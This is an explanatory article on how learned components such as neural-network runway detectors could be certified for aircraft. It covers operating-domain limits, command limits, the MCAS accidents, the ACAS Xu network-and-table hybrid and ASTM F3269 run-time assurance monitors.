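# Operating limits and independent run-time monitors as a way to certify AI in aircraft

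## Why aircraft certification rules fit learned software badly

Run-time assurance (RTA) is a way of keeping a system safe by checking one of its functions during operation and overriding that function when it is likely to cause harm. Aircraft makers are interested in it because of machine learning. A neural network that finds the runway in a camera image learns to do so from example pictures, rather than following rules written by a programmer. Software like this, called a learned component, could do jobs on board that conventional programs do poorly or not at all, but it fits badly with the rules authorities use to approve aircraft.

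The two most important authorities here, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), ask a developer to show, before an aircraft enters service, that each system does its job and does nothing harmful besides. In *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues summarize the accepted path to certification in three principles: intent, correctness and innocuity. Innocuity, the absence of any harmful unintended function, is the hardest of the three to show for learned components.

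### Failure classes and the one-in-a-billion target

Certification starts from the consequences of failure. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, ask what would happen if each one stopped working or worked incorrectly, and assign each resulting "failure condition" to one of five classes. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how rigorously the developer must work. For large aeroplanes, the scheme is as follows.

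| Failure class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | C |
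| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

Regulators use the term "extremely improbable" for the top row. Sassofia (2024), a training firm that reproduces EASA's guidance, gives 1 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour as the upper limit on the probability of a catastrophic failure condition. Sassofia says the term covers failures so unlikely that nobody expects one during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type.

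The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the number from an objective of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. It assumes that a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and dividing 10⁻⁷ by 100 gives a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each. Because 100 is a round assumption, the target is best read as an order of magnitude. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 90 million hours. Over that time, one failure condition at the limit would produce 0.09 expected accidents, and 100 such conditions would produce nine.

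The rules require more than showing that a failure is rare. Under the fail-safe concept, a designer must assume that any single element can fail during any one flight, however improbable that is. The FAA's older guidance, *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), lists design principles for coping with such failures and warns that one principle alone is seldom adequate. Its current successor, *AC 25.1309-1B*, separately addresses common-cause failures, in which one event or flaw defeats several protections at once. Aircraft designers were therefore backing up components they did not fully trust long before anyone proposed using a neural network as such a component.

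### What DO-178C asks of software

Probabilities of this sort suit parts that wear out, but software fails because of mistakes in the program, which produce the same wrong result every time the triggering inputs arrive. No test campaign could run long enough to show a failure rate of one in a billion hours. Regulators therefore ask for rigorous development instead of a failure rate. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, describes the resulting scale, which runs from level A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to level E, for functions with no safety effect. These are the design assurance levels (DALs) in the table, which much of the literature calls "development assurance levels".

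For software, the rigour comes mainly from DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA publishes and both the FAA and EASA accept. Under this standard, developers write requirements for what the software must do, refine these into more detailed requirements, and write code that implements them. They trace the links in both directions, so that every requirement leads to some code and every piece of code to a requirement. They also derive the tests from the requirements, including tests of abnormal conditions. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* mentions equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data as examples of such conditions.

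While those tests run, a tool measures structural coverage by recording which parts of the code they execute. At level C the tests must execute every statement. At level B they must also produce every outcome of each decision, and at level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. This measurement helps establish innocuity, because if some code has not run after the developer has tested every requirement, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the program contains something nobody asked for. Much of this checking, and more of it at higher levels, must also be independent, meaning that the person who verifies a piece of work is not the person who produced it.

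This approach has a good record, but the reasons for its success are less certain. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) considers the evidence that the standard's previous edition, DO-178B, was effective and then discusses possible explanations. If it is unclear which activities make the standard effective, it is also hard to say which of them a new kind of software could do without.

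### A test that covers everything and shows nothing

A toy case makes the difficulty concrete. Suppose a runway detector takes two numbers between 0 and 1 from a camera image: *c*, the brightness of a strip down the middle, and *e*, the brightness of the ground on either side. The program computes

s = 2c − e − 0.5

and outputs *s*, where a positive value means "runway". The 2, the −1 in front of *e* and the −0.5 are the trained parameters; in a neural network most of these numbers go by the name of weights.

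The tester supplies one picture of a dry runway, with *c* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.3. The output is 1.0, which is correct, and the test has executed every line of the program, so statement coverage is complete. The aircraft then flies over a snow-covered field, where *c* and *e* are both 0.9. The output is 0.4, so the program reports a runway where there is none. The same lines ran in the same order, so the coverage report is unchanged.

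Changing one weight from −1 to −2 makes the detector classify both pictures correctly, with scores of 0.7 for the runway and −0.5 for the snow. The code stays the same. Structural coverage could not reveal the faulty weight because it only measures which lines and branches of code the tests run. A version with random weights would also get full coverage.

Real networks behave the same way on a larger scale. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, points out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage. Testers can't try every possible image either, because even a 10 by 10 pixel greyscale image with 256 shades has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible versions. Schweiger and colleagues consider exhaustive testing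 valid for learned components with few enough inputs and states, but that rules out components that process camera images.

### The industry's own list of gaps

SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE set out the wider mismatch in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a joint "statement of concerns" that SAE issued as AIR6988 and EUROCAE as ER-022. It compares existing standards for aerospace software, hardware and whole systems with a typical way of developing machine learning, and outlines what a new standard would have to supply. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that the traditional methods are not sufficient on their own.

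The first difficulty is writing detailed requirements. An engineer can write "detect the runway", but cannot break that down into statements about pixels that someone could turn into code. The detail is in the training images. Schweiger and colleagues describe the data as containing the requirements invisibly, in place of written ones. If the training set has no images of snow, a requirement is missing, and a reviewer who reads documents will have a hard time noticing. This is why the statement raises concerns about whether training data are complete, correct and representative.

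Tracing the program back to its requirements also fails. An engineer can still say what the −1 in the toy detector is for, but no one can point to a weight in a deep network and name the requirement it implements, so developers can't show that every part of the program has a reason to be there. Unintended behaviour becomes harder to predict and detect, and the network's designers may be unable to explain it when it occurs. Bezzecchi and colleagues also point out that developers train a network on powerful computers and then run it on small embedded ones, and that subtle differences can arise between the two.

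Learned components are also hard to include in a safety assessment of the whole system. Machine-learning engineers report statistical measures such as accuracy, while the assessment needs the probability of a failure condition per flight hour. A detector that is right on 99.99% of images and processes ten images a second makes 3.6 mistakes an hour on average. Most would be harmless, and a filter could remove many of them. But mistakes may also come in runs, since successive images look alike, and the accuracy figure alone is not enough to work out how likely an accident is.

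The statement comes from a committee whose task was to write a new standard, so it had a strong incentive to find fault with the old ones. Still, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, both the FAA and EASA have endorsed the concerns, and anyone can reproduce the coverage problem on paper. A learned component may be safer than the program it replaces, but the customary evidence is not enough to determine whether it is.

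### Frozen models and models that learn in service

Much of the early discussion treated frozen models and models that learn in service as one problem. The developer trains a frozen model on the ground, tests it and installs it, and its weights do not change in flight. A model that learns in service keeps adjusting its weights as it flies. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, flown on an F-15 to compensate for damage to the aircraft, used networks of both kinds. The FAA calls the two kinds "learned" and "learning" and intends to approve only the "learned" kind at first.

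Freezing a model removes one objection, because on suitable hardware a frozen model is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, and the software that an authority examines is the software that flies. But a frozen, deterministic model can still be wrong, as the toy detector was when it reported a runway in the snow. Requirements, traceability and coverage remain problems for any learned component. Learning in service adds another, because the model changes during the flight and the evidence gathered beforehand describes an earlier version. The distinction between frozen models and those that learn in service can also blur over time, as operators collect new data and developers retrain the frozen model on them. Each retrained version raises the question of how much of the old evidence still applies.

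### The proposal to limit and monitor

If developers cannot show in advance that a learned component is safe, they might confine it and check it in flight. *AI in safety-certification efforts evolving*, an article in the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems, contains an early and blunt version of this proposal. Its web page has no date, but the magazine's newsletter *Avionics Design* (2019) printed its opening words on 19 March 2019 under the name of Mariana Iriarte, the magazine's technology editor. Iriarte's (2019) companion piece of 7 March, *Avionics safety certification for UASs must juggle security, multicore, mission challenges*, quotes the same four interviewees. The article therefore dates from March 2019 or very shortly before.

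One of the four was Vance Hilderman, chief technical officer of AFuzion, an aviation-standards training company. He told the magazine that he expected certification to start with predictive AI that had "bounded limit frameworks and real-time external monitors". He expected simple ground systems for scheduling and routing first, then limited AI in aircraft by 2022 to 2024, and deep learning only after 2025. This schedule proved somewhat early, because Bezzecchi and colleagues still expected the first formal European approvals at the end of 2025.

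Hilderman's reason for this order was that true machine learning implies software that evolves in real time and that nobody can fully verify beforehand. That objection applies to software that keeps learning in service, so it does not cover a deep network with frozen weights. He also left "bounded limit frameworks" undefined, which could mean limits on where the system operates, on what it may command, or on what it may learn. As evidence, his remark is an informed guess by someone in the industry, though it does mention the two main elements, limits and an outside monitor, together.

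Ray Petty, then a vice president at the software company Wind River, set out three options more fully in the same article. Developers can isolate the AI in a part of the computer that has no safety function and have safety monitors check its output. The industry can change the safety process to allow non-deterministic code. Or researchers can make the AI deterministic. Petty called all three research areas, but said that the isolation itself was already possible on a product his company sells. Freezing the weights largely achieves the third option, but the snowfield example shows how little of the problem this solves. Changing the process is slow work for regulators and standards committees. Isolation with monitoring requires the least change to existing rules, because the conventional standards can still apply to every part that safety depends on.

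Schweiger and colleagues say that this arrangement complies fully with current regulations, and they see no reason why any kind of AI, even one that learns in service, could not fly inside such a "safety container". Their condition is that developers can build the monitor and the backup by methods that authorities already certify, and keep both strictly separate from the AI. This condition is hard to meet. Schweiger and colleagues cite a finding that certified backup controllers will not be possible for every application, and a backup needs a traditional algorithm for the same problem that may have led the developer to use machine learning.

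The standards organisation ASTM (2021), in its practice F3269-21, contrasts run-time assurance with traditional "design-time assurance", in which developers establish trust in each component before the flight. The practice allows run-time assurance to replace design-time assurance or be combined with it. The developer first sets an operational design domain, which states the conditions under which the learned component is designed to work, and output limits, which bound what it may command or report. During flight, a separate safety monitor, assured by conventional means, checks whether the aircraft is about to cross a safety limit. A switch lets the learned component's commands through unless the monitor detects that this is about to happen, in which case the switch gives control to a recovery function, an assured fallback designed to keep the aircraft safe.

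## Limits on operating conditions and on commands

The operational design domain (ODD) limits a learned component's inputs, and output limits restrict its outputs. The toy runway detector, with its score *s* = 2*c* − *e* − 0.5, shows what an input limit can and cannot do. On an evenly bright field, the central strip *c* and the ground *e* beside it are equal, so *s* = *e* − 0.5, and the detector reports a runway only if the field is brighter than 0.5. If the developer forbids its use over ground brighter than 0.5, it can no longer mistake an even snowfield for a runway, without any change to its weights. But the detector is then also off over pale desert, where it might have found real runways. The limit doesn't help with a concrete road through dark grass, because the road has the same values as the real runway, *c* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.3, and no limit on *c* and *e* can separate the two.

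### From the intended operation to the ODD

EASA describes how to derive such conditions in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which is early guidance and not a rule. The developer starts with a concept of operations, which states who will use the system, for which tasks and in what scenarios, including those where the AI performs badly. The developer uses it to define the operational domain (OD), the conditions under which the whole system must work, and then refines the OD into an ODD for the part that contains the trained model.

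EASA wants the extra layer because aircraft makers have always stated operating conditions, but less formally than machine learning needs, and because conditions written for a whole system are too coarse to guide the choice of training data. For example, a landing system's OD might include "daytime", but someone collecting images needs to know how bright or dark they may be. EASA also wants developers to record any case where the permitted range of one parameter depends on the value of another.

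The ODD can be smaller than the OD. In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues consider a match between the two ideal, because the learned component could then be used throughout the operation. A narrower ODD, such as daytime only, reduces the work of training and validation. But the aircraft can then be allowed to fly in conditions where its learned component is not allowed to run, and the pilot or an automatic check has to detect those conditions.

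One example comes from a drone that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) flew to imitate an air taxi approaching its landing spot. A learned component looked for people on the ground. Its operational design domain (ODD) was an altitude of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of up to 10 metres per second, and pitch and roll within 10 degrees of level. These limits come from the training images. Above 50 metres people would look smaller than in those images, below 20 metres they would look larger, and high speed could blur the picture. Basing the limits on the training images makes them easy to defend, but it is not evidence that the detector performs well throughout the ODD.

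There is no settled way to define an ODD. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) starts from a "system-level Operational Design Domain" and passes it down to the machine-learning component, so it uses "ODD" for what EASA calls the OD. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA does not specify tools or processes for meeting its objectives, and offers a procedure for deriving the ODD from the concept of operations, the OD and a breakdown of the system's functions. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts from the parameters and kinds of data that the component can encounter in operation, whereas the car industry builds ODDs from driving scenarios.

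### A sample ODD for a runway camera

EASA's concept paper includes a worked example of a landing aid from Daedalean for light aircraft on hard runways in clear daytime weather. A camera in the nose supplies images of 512 by 512 pixels. The OD parameters are altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather, and the ODD adds image brightness and contrast. The example gives no ranges for these parameters, so the values below are invented to show what a filled-in version could look like.

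| Condition | OD of the landing system | ODD of the runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway threshold | 0 to 10 km | 0.5 to 3 km |
| Glide angle | 2.5° to 4.5° | 2.7° to 3.5° |
| Light | Daytime | Sun at least 10° above the horizon; average image brightness 60 to 200 on a scale of 0 to 255 |
| Visibility | At least 5 km | At least 5 km, with no rain or snow falling |
| Runway type | Any paved runway | Paved, 30 to 60 m wide, clear of snow |

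The 3 km limit could come from the camera's resolution. Suppose the camera has a 60-degree field of view across 512 pixels, or about 0.12 degrees per pixel. A runway 30 metres wide then spans about five pixels at 3 km and between two and three at 6 km. If tests show that the network places the runway's corners unreliably when the runway is less than five pixels wide, the limit is 3 km. A runway 60 metres wide would still span five pixels at 6 km, so a less restrictive ODD could set the maximum distance at 100 times the runway's width. EASA wants dependencies like this one, between distance and runway width, to be recorded.

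Tests have to cover the limits of each range as well as the middle. In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, Torens and Gupta propose generating scenarios both within the ODD and on its edges. Four of the ranges in the table (distance, glide angle, brightness and width) have two ends, which gives 16 combinations of extremes. Ten such ranges would give 1,024, even without varying the weather or the scenery.

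### Conditions that nobody can write as a range

Runway markings are a harder case. Some runways have faded paint, dark patches of tyre rubber, a threshold that the airport has moved, or a large X to show that the runway is closed. A developer can add the limit "standard markings only", but must then define "standard". A database can list the markings a runway ought to have, but these may differ from the markings actually there, for example when repainting is unfinished.

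Torens and colleagues mention a similar problem with road vehicles, where an ODD can list cobblestones as a type of surface but a sensor may have trouble telling them from concrete. One remedy they cite is to define everyday terms through measurements, so that "light rain" means droplets below a set size and a rain rate below a set value. "Unusual marking" can't be defined this way because it has no physical quantity to measure, and a marking is unusual only by comparison with the ones the developers had in mind.

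The underlying difficulty is that requirements about pixels are hard to write. Sarathy, Baruah and colleagues, in *Realizing the Promise of Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, observe that no machine-checkable rule distinguishes the pixels of a pedestrian from those of a colour photograph of a person. They conclude that the case for a learned perception system must rest on extensive testing and on an argument that the training data are adequate. EASA's example relies partly on this kind of case. Its developers make sure to include test images of runways the network has not trained on, so the results give some evidence of how it performs on unfamiliar runways. That evidence covers only average performance on runways similar to those in the test set.

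An operator could avoid the problem by approving a list of named runways and inspecting each one regularly. This replaces a vague condition with one that anybody can check, but the landing aid would then be unavailable at most airports.

### Limits on what the component may command

An ODD does not address what happens when the component makes an error while operating within it. Output limits do. With them, the developer has to show that the aircraft survives the worst sequence of commands the limits permit, rather than show what the network will do.

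Suppose a learned component adjusts the pitch trim, which sets how strongly the tail pushes the nose up or down. The simplest limit caps the size of each adjustment, for example at 1 degree. A rate limit, such as 0.2 degrees per second, gives the pilots or a monitor time to react. A duration limit stops each adjustment after a set time, such as five seconds. With that rate and duration, one adjustment can move the trim by at most 0.2 × 5 = 1 degree.

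But trim stays where the last command left it. If the component can intervene again, ten interventions can move the trim by 10 degrees even though each one stays within all the limits described so far. Devices that hold their position therefore also need a limit on cumulative authority, the total change the component may cause from a fixed reference point.

A component that only reports information can have limits too. Conventional software can reject a runway position that jumps further between two images than the aircraft could have flown. This check catches sudden, large errors but misses steady ones, such as a glide path that is consistently half a degree too low, which puts the aircraft about 26 metres too low at a distance of 3 km.

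Sarathy and colleagues, from Northrop Grumman and academia, propose "bounded behavior assurance", which keeps the state of the whole aircraft within set bounds. The developer specifies in advance which states are safe. The system pursues its mission until it nears the edge of that set, then gives priority to staying inside. The bounds also cover timing. If one stage of a calculation runs late, the computer uses a simpler, faster method for the next stage so that the answer still arrives by its deadline.

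The paper outlines the method and lists open problems, but it reports no trial. One problem is that users keep finding new missions for a drone, which changes the set of states that counts as safe. Another is that some situations will be unforeseen. It is also unclear how to combine the uncertainty of several sensors with that of prior knowledge into a single safe boundary.

### MCAS and the limit on each activation

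The Boeing 737 MAX shows why cumulative authority matters. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was conventional software with no learned components. When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. In the final design, each activation at low speed could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full activation took just over nine seconds. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up, MCAS reset and could activate again five seconds after they released the trim switch.

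Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two accidents. On both flights a false reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau gave the recorded stabilizer positions for the second flight in its preliminary report of April 2019, in trim units of about one degree each:

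| Event | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| First activation, 9 seconds | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Pilots trim the nose up | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Second activation, 5 seconds after they stop | 2.4 | 0.4 |

Neither activation exceeded 2.5 units, but together they left the stabilizer 4.2 units from where it started in less than half a minute. The pilots then trimmed part of the way back and switched off the electric trim. They later used the electric trim again, and a further activation moved the stabilizer from 2.3 to 1.0 units shortly before the recording ended.

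The offset after several activations is the total MCAS added minus the total the pilots removed. If the pilots fully undo each activation, the offset returns to zero and the limit on each activation is enough. Boeing had assumed that pilots could hold the aircraft with the control column and then trim away the offset. The final report on the Lion Air accident by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (October 2019) found that, contrary to Boeing's hazard assessment, repeated activations with incomplete corrections could build up an offset too large to counter with the column alone. The limit therefore depended on an assumption about how pilots would respond, which the software did not enforce.

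The MCAS redesign that the FAA approved in November 2020 compares two sensors and allows one activation each time the wing's angle becomes too steep. It also prevents MCAS from moving the stabilizer further than the pilots can counter with the column. A learned component would need the same kind of limit, measured from a reference point that neither its own commands nor a partial correction by the pilots can reset.

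### A neural network with a table behind it

When a network has few inputs, it can be possible to prove that its answers are correct throughout a region of those inputs, which is a stronger guarantee than a cap on the damage. Researchers have studied such proofs most closely on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its horizontal part takes the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, the time until they pass, and its previous advisory. It issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right.

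The original design looks up the advisory in a table. According to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the raw calculation behind the table fills hundreds of gigabytes, and even a version reduced about 180-fold exceeds 2 GB, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Neural networks can approximate the table in far less space, but they give the wrong advisory for some inputs. Developers had run an earlier certification exercise on 1.5 million simulated encounters. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a tool for proving properties of neural networks, explains that such testing isn't enough for a network because its inputs vary continuously and faults can lie between the tested points.

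Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, combined the network and the table. As Christensen and colleagues describe the method, it first divides the input space into boxes whose edges are the table's grid values. For each box, a verification tool works out which advisories the network could give anywhere inside and checks them against the table. The network is used in boxes where the tool can confirm agreement. The table entries for all other boxes are stored in a small backup, the "safety net". In flight, conventional software checks whether the current encounter falls in a stored box. If it does, the aircraft uses the table's advisory, and otherwise it uses the network's.

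The toy detector shows how a tool can check a whole box at once. If *c* is between 0.8 and 1.0 and *e* is between 0.2 and 0.4, the lowest possible score is 2 × 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.7, so the answer is "runway" at every point in the box. If *c* is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *e* is between 0.2 and 0.6, the score ranges from −0.3 to 0.5. The answer changes somewhere inside this box, so the box would go to the table.

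In a deep network, bounds calculated layer by layer are wider than the true range, so a quick check can fail to verify a box where the network is right. Damour and colleagues therefore first used DeepPoly, a fast tool that calculates such bounds, and passed the undecided boxes to two slower solvers, Reluplex and Planet. These solvers reason about which of the network's units are active, because once that is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations. The number of possible activation patterns can double with every added unit, so the computation Reluplex needs grows exponentially with network size, as Christensen and colleagues report.

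The results cover only a small part of the problem. Damour and colleagues fixed the time until the aircraft pass at zero and the two speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second, which left 304,000 three-dimensional boxes. In their two best designs, the networks agreed with the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%, and the backup tables took up 162 kB and 39 kB. Under these fixed conditions, the combined system matches the table everywhere because the backup covers whatever the tools could not confirm. Covering other speeds and times would require repeating the work.

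The size of the memory saving is uncertain because the published figures differ. Christensen and colleagues give sizes of roughly 122 MB and 218 MB for the networks in these two designs. Pagetti (2023), in slides on related work in Toulouse, reports a reduction from 4 GB to 3 MB with 45 networks. Forty-five networks with six hidden layers of 50 units each would have about 600,000 parameters and take up 2.4 MB at four bytes per parameter, close to the 3 MB in the slides. The two accounts may describe different sets of networks. The networks would fit in 512 MB by either account.

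### Later work on the hybrid

*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* built a structured argument for certifying the ACAS Xu design, following the standard that the joint EUROCAE and SAE group was drafting. The argument's central step is that the table is the specification, so if the hybrid agrees with the table everywhere, the developer has checked every requirement.

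Christensen and colleagues at DLR then studied how large the network should be. They used HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical avoidance, and, unlike the earlier group, released their implementation. Networks with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units worked best and reproduced at least 97% of the data. The whole system, including a table for the remaining errors, shrank almost a thousandfold for HCAS and more than tenfold for VCAS.

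They compared the network with the table at every grid point, whereas Damour and colleagues had earlier verified the continuous space inside each box. Real encounters fall between grid points, so the newer guarantee applies in flight only if the software first converts each encounter to a grid point, for instance by rounding. The test systems are also small. HCAS holds both aircraft at 200 feet per second, and the full specifications have up to 10,000 times as many states.

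Agreement with the table also does not prove that aircraft will not collide. *Reluplex* and similar tools mostly check single outputs, whereas a collision results from a sequence of them. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examined whole encounters by working backwards from collisions. It found cases in which the early networks led the aircraft into a collision, even under the favourable assumptions of perfect sensors and an intruder flying straight ahead. The hybrid would remove any such case that arises because a network departs from the table, but not any that arises from the table itself.

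### What tighter limits cost

In the hybrid, the memory needed to enforce a limit can be measured. Christensen and colleagues note that even a very poor network becomes safe if the backup table is large enough. In the extreme case, the table supplies every output and the network is not used. A better network needs a smaller table but takes up more memory, so the developer can add the two sizes and look for the smallest total.

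In other cases, it is harder to calculate how much usefulness a limit takes away. With the sample ODD above, an aircraft flying at 35 metres per second would spend about 71 seconds between 3 km and 0.5 km from the runway. The whole approach from 10 km takes 286 seconds, so the detector would help for a quarter of it, and only on dry days at suitable runways. MCAS shows the pressure to loosen a limit. Boeing's early design let it move the stabilizer only 0.6 degrees per activation. The company raised this to 2.5 degrees when it extended the function to low speeds, where the stabilizer has to move further for the same effect. The tighter limit would have been easier to defend, but MCAS could not have done what was needed at low speeds within it.

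ACAS Xu avoids most of this tension because the table already contained every correct answer. The network only saves memory, so the system can use the table instead wherever a proof fails. A runway detector has no such table, and if one existed, nobody would need to train a network. Proof over bounded regions is therefore strongest for tasks that conventional software can already do. For a camera-based system, the developer can set limits on the range, the light and the size of a correction, but a wrong answer within those limits will still reach the aircraft unless something else checks it in flight.

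## How an assured monitor is built around a learned component

The usual design for checking a learned component in flight comes from control engineering, where it is called the Simplex architecture. Its inventors wanted to try a new controller on a working machine, or upgrade an old one, without putting the machine at risk, so they backed up the new controller with a simpler, better-verified one and logic to switch between the two. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto, Sha and two co-authors, and the aerospace version to a 2001 article by Lui Sha, who summed up the idea as using simplicity to control complexity.

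Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory were calling this "run time assurance" by 2013, and a 2015 study extended it to several recovery functions and layers of control. ASTM published its practice F3269 in 2017, revised it in 2021, and still lists the 2021 edition as active. Nagarajan and colleagues belonged to the group that wrote the revision, so their paper is a good guide to what the group intended but not a neutral assessment of the result.

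### The parts, in the order data flows

A drone might use a learned component to steer around other aircraft, whose positions it receives by ADS-B, a radio system in which each aircraft broadcasts its position. The drone also has a certified altimeter and a second sensor that directly measures the range and bearing of nearby aircraft. In ASTM's terms, the altimeter supplies assured data because there is enough evidence that it was developed rigorously. ADS-B reports are unassured data because there is no guarantee that what another aircraft sends is correct.

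| Part | What enters | What leaves | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Assured and unassured data; sometimes the learned component's output | Checked data, with a note of their quality | Accepts false data or rejects true data |
| Learned component | Any data it needs | Commands or reports | Gives a wrong, late, missing or malformed output |
| Safety monitor | Checked data | The choice of one source for the switch | Misses a danger, reacts late or takes over needlessly |
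| Switch | The monitor's choice and the outputs of all sources | The output of the chosen source | Sticks, or jolts the aircraft when it changes source |
| Recovery function | Checked data | A safe alternative command | Is unavailable, or cannot keep the aircraft within its limits |

The four conventional parts around the learned component need assurance at the level that the component's own job would demand. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if that job would call for level A, the parts that constrain the component need level A too. The network itself needs no particular level, so the most rigorous work goes into the conventional parts. However, ASTM advises designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed function.

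The input manager first checks whether each value is valid on its own. In ASTM's example, an electronic compass sends its heading as a 32-bit integer, which has more than four billion possible values. Only those from 0 to 360 are headings, so the input manager marks anything else as invalid. It then checks whether values make sense together and over time. If an ADS-B report places an aircraft 2 km from where it was one second earlier, the aircraft would have to be flying at 2,000 metres per second, so the input manager should reject the report. Neither check detects a transmitter that reports a nonexistent aircraft moving smoothly at 100 metres per second. To detect that, the drone has to compare the reports with data from its second sensor.

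The learned component sends its output straight to the switch. If the monitor checks that output as well as the aircraft's behaviour, it also receives a copy. In the published 2021 edition, this copy passes through the input manager, which protects the monitor from malformed messages, such as a steering command whose value is not a number. The working group was still debating this route while the edition was in draft.

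The safety monitor compares what it observes with a trigger threshold, which is set inside the safety limits so that the recovery function can act before the aircraft crosses them. A designer may build the monitor from several smaller ones, for instance one for traffic and one for terrain, but their outputs can conflict. If one calls for a descent and the other for a climb, an "arbitrator" has to choose, perhaps by picking the action with the least risky outcome.

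The switch's most dangerous failure is hard to notice. In normal flight the switch connects the learned component to the aircraft, so one stuck in that position looks like a working one until the monitor commands a change to the recovery function. ASTM requires designers to detect and handle failures of the assured parts, which for the switch implies regular tests. Designers must also prevent harmful jolts when the switch changes position. If the learned component is commanding 20 degrees of bank and the recovery function commands level flight, an abrupt change from one to the other could upset the aircraft.

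The recovery function accepts only data that has passed the input manager, and its output must be ready when the monitor selects it. If its software needs time to start up after an alarm, the designer must count that time as part of the recovery. A human can serve as either the recovery function or the unassured function.

ASTM also requires designers to work out where the whole arrangement is effective. For each recovery function they find the set of operating conditions, *R*, in which they can show beforehand that it keeps the aircraft safe. For each monitor they find the set, *M*, in which they can show that it detects misbehaviour. The system's coverage is then

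(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

or all conditions in which at least one recovery function and at least one monitor work. If the drone's only monitor works between 30 and 300 metres above the ground, and its only recovery function works from 60 metres upwards, the coverage is 60 to 300 metres. Designers must keep the system within that range.

The formula is too loose because it does not check that the monitor and the recovery function address the same danger. Suppose that at 80 metres the drone has a working terrain monitor, but the only recovery function available is a level turn away from traffic. The formula counts 80 metres as covered, although the turn may not keep the drone clear of rising ground. ASTM separately requires the monitor to select a "suitable" recovery function, so a designer who follows the whole practice should find the gap that the coverage calculation misses.

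### What the 2021 edition changed

The earlier edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), addressed drones with software that was hard to predict. ASTM's marked-up comparison of the two editions shows that the 2021 edition widened this to any function without accepted assurance evidence, including hardware, car parts and software whose source code the buyer never sees. Parts of the practice may also suit crewed aircraft and ground systems.

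In the 2017 version, the monitor checked only the aircraft's state. The revision lets it also check the learned component's output, so it can stop a bad command before the aircraft responds. The revision also defines coverage and replaces the labels "pedigreed" and "non-pedigreed" with "assured" and "unassured".

The 2021 edition also introduced the aim of letting developers upgrade the unassured function after certification, for example by retraining a model, with as little change to the approval as possible. This makes sense if the safety argument rests entirely on the assured parts, since retraining doesn't alter them. But a retrained network may fail in new ways or trigger the monitor more often, so its developer still has to check that the limits are adequate and the false-alarm rate is acceptable.

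### From a hazard to a rule with a time limit

The practice describes an architecture, and a designer has to derive testable requirements from it. In *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues derive such requirements for a detect-and-avoid system, which finds other aircraft and proposes ways around them. They work at the air-taxi maker Volocopter, DLR and CISPA, a German information security research centre.

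An aircraft that turns to avoid traffic may create a new conflict if the traffic is not where its ADS-B signal places it. The false position may come from a faulty transmitter or from an attacker. According to a 2017 white paper from the standards body RTCA, US policy allows an automatic system to manoeuvre against an ADS-B track only if a second sensor has confirmed it. RTCA's detect-and-avoid standard, DO-365, requires the two sources to agree to within 0.25 nautical miles in range, 45 degrees in bearing and 200 feet in altitude, and the system must repeat this validation every ten seconds. The interval is based on a closing speed of no more than 600 knots, at which the two aircraft get 1.7 nautical miles closer in ten seconds.

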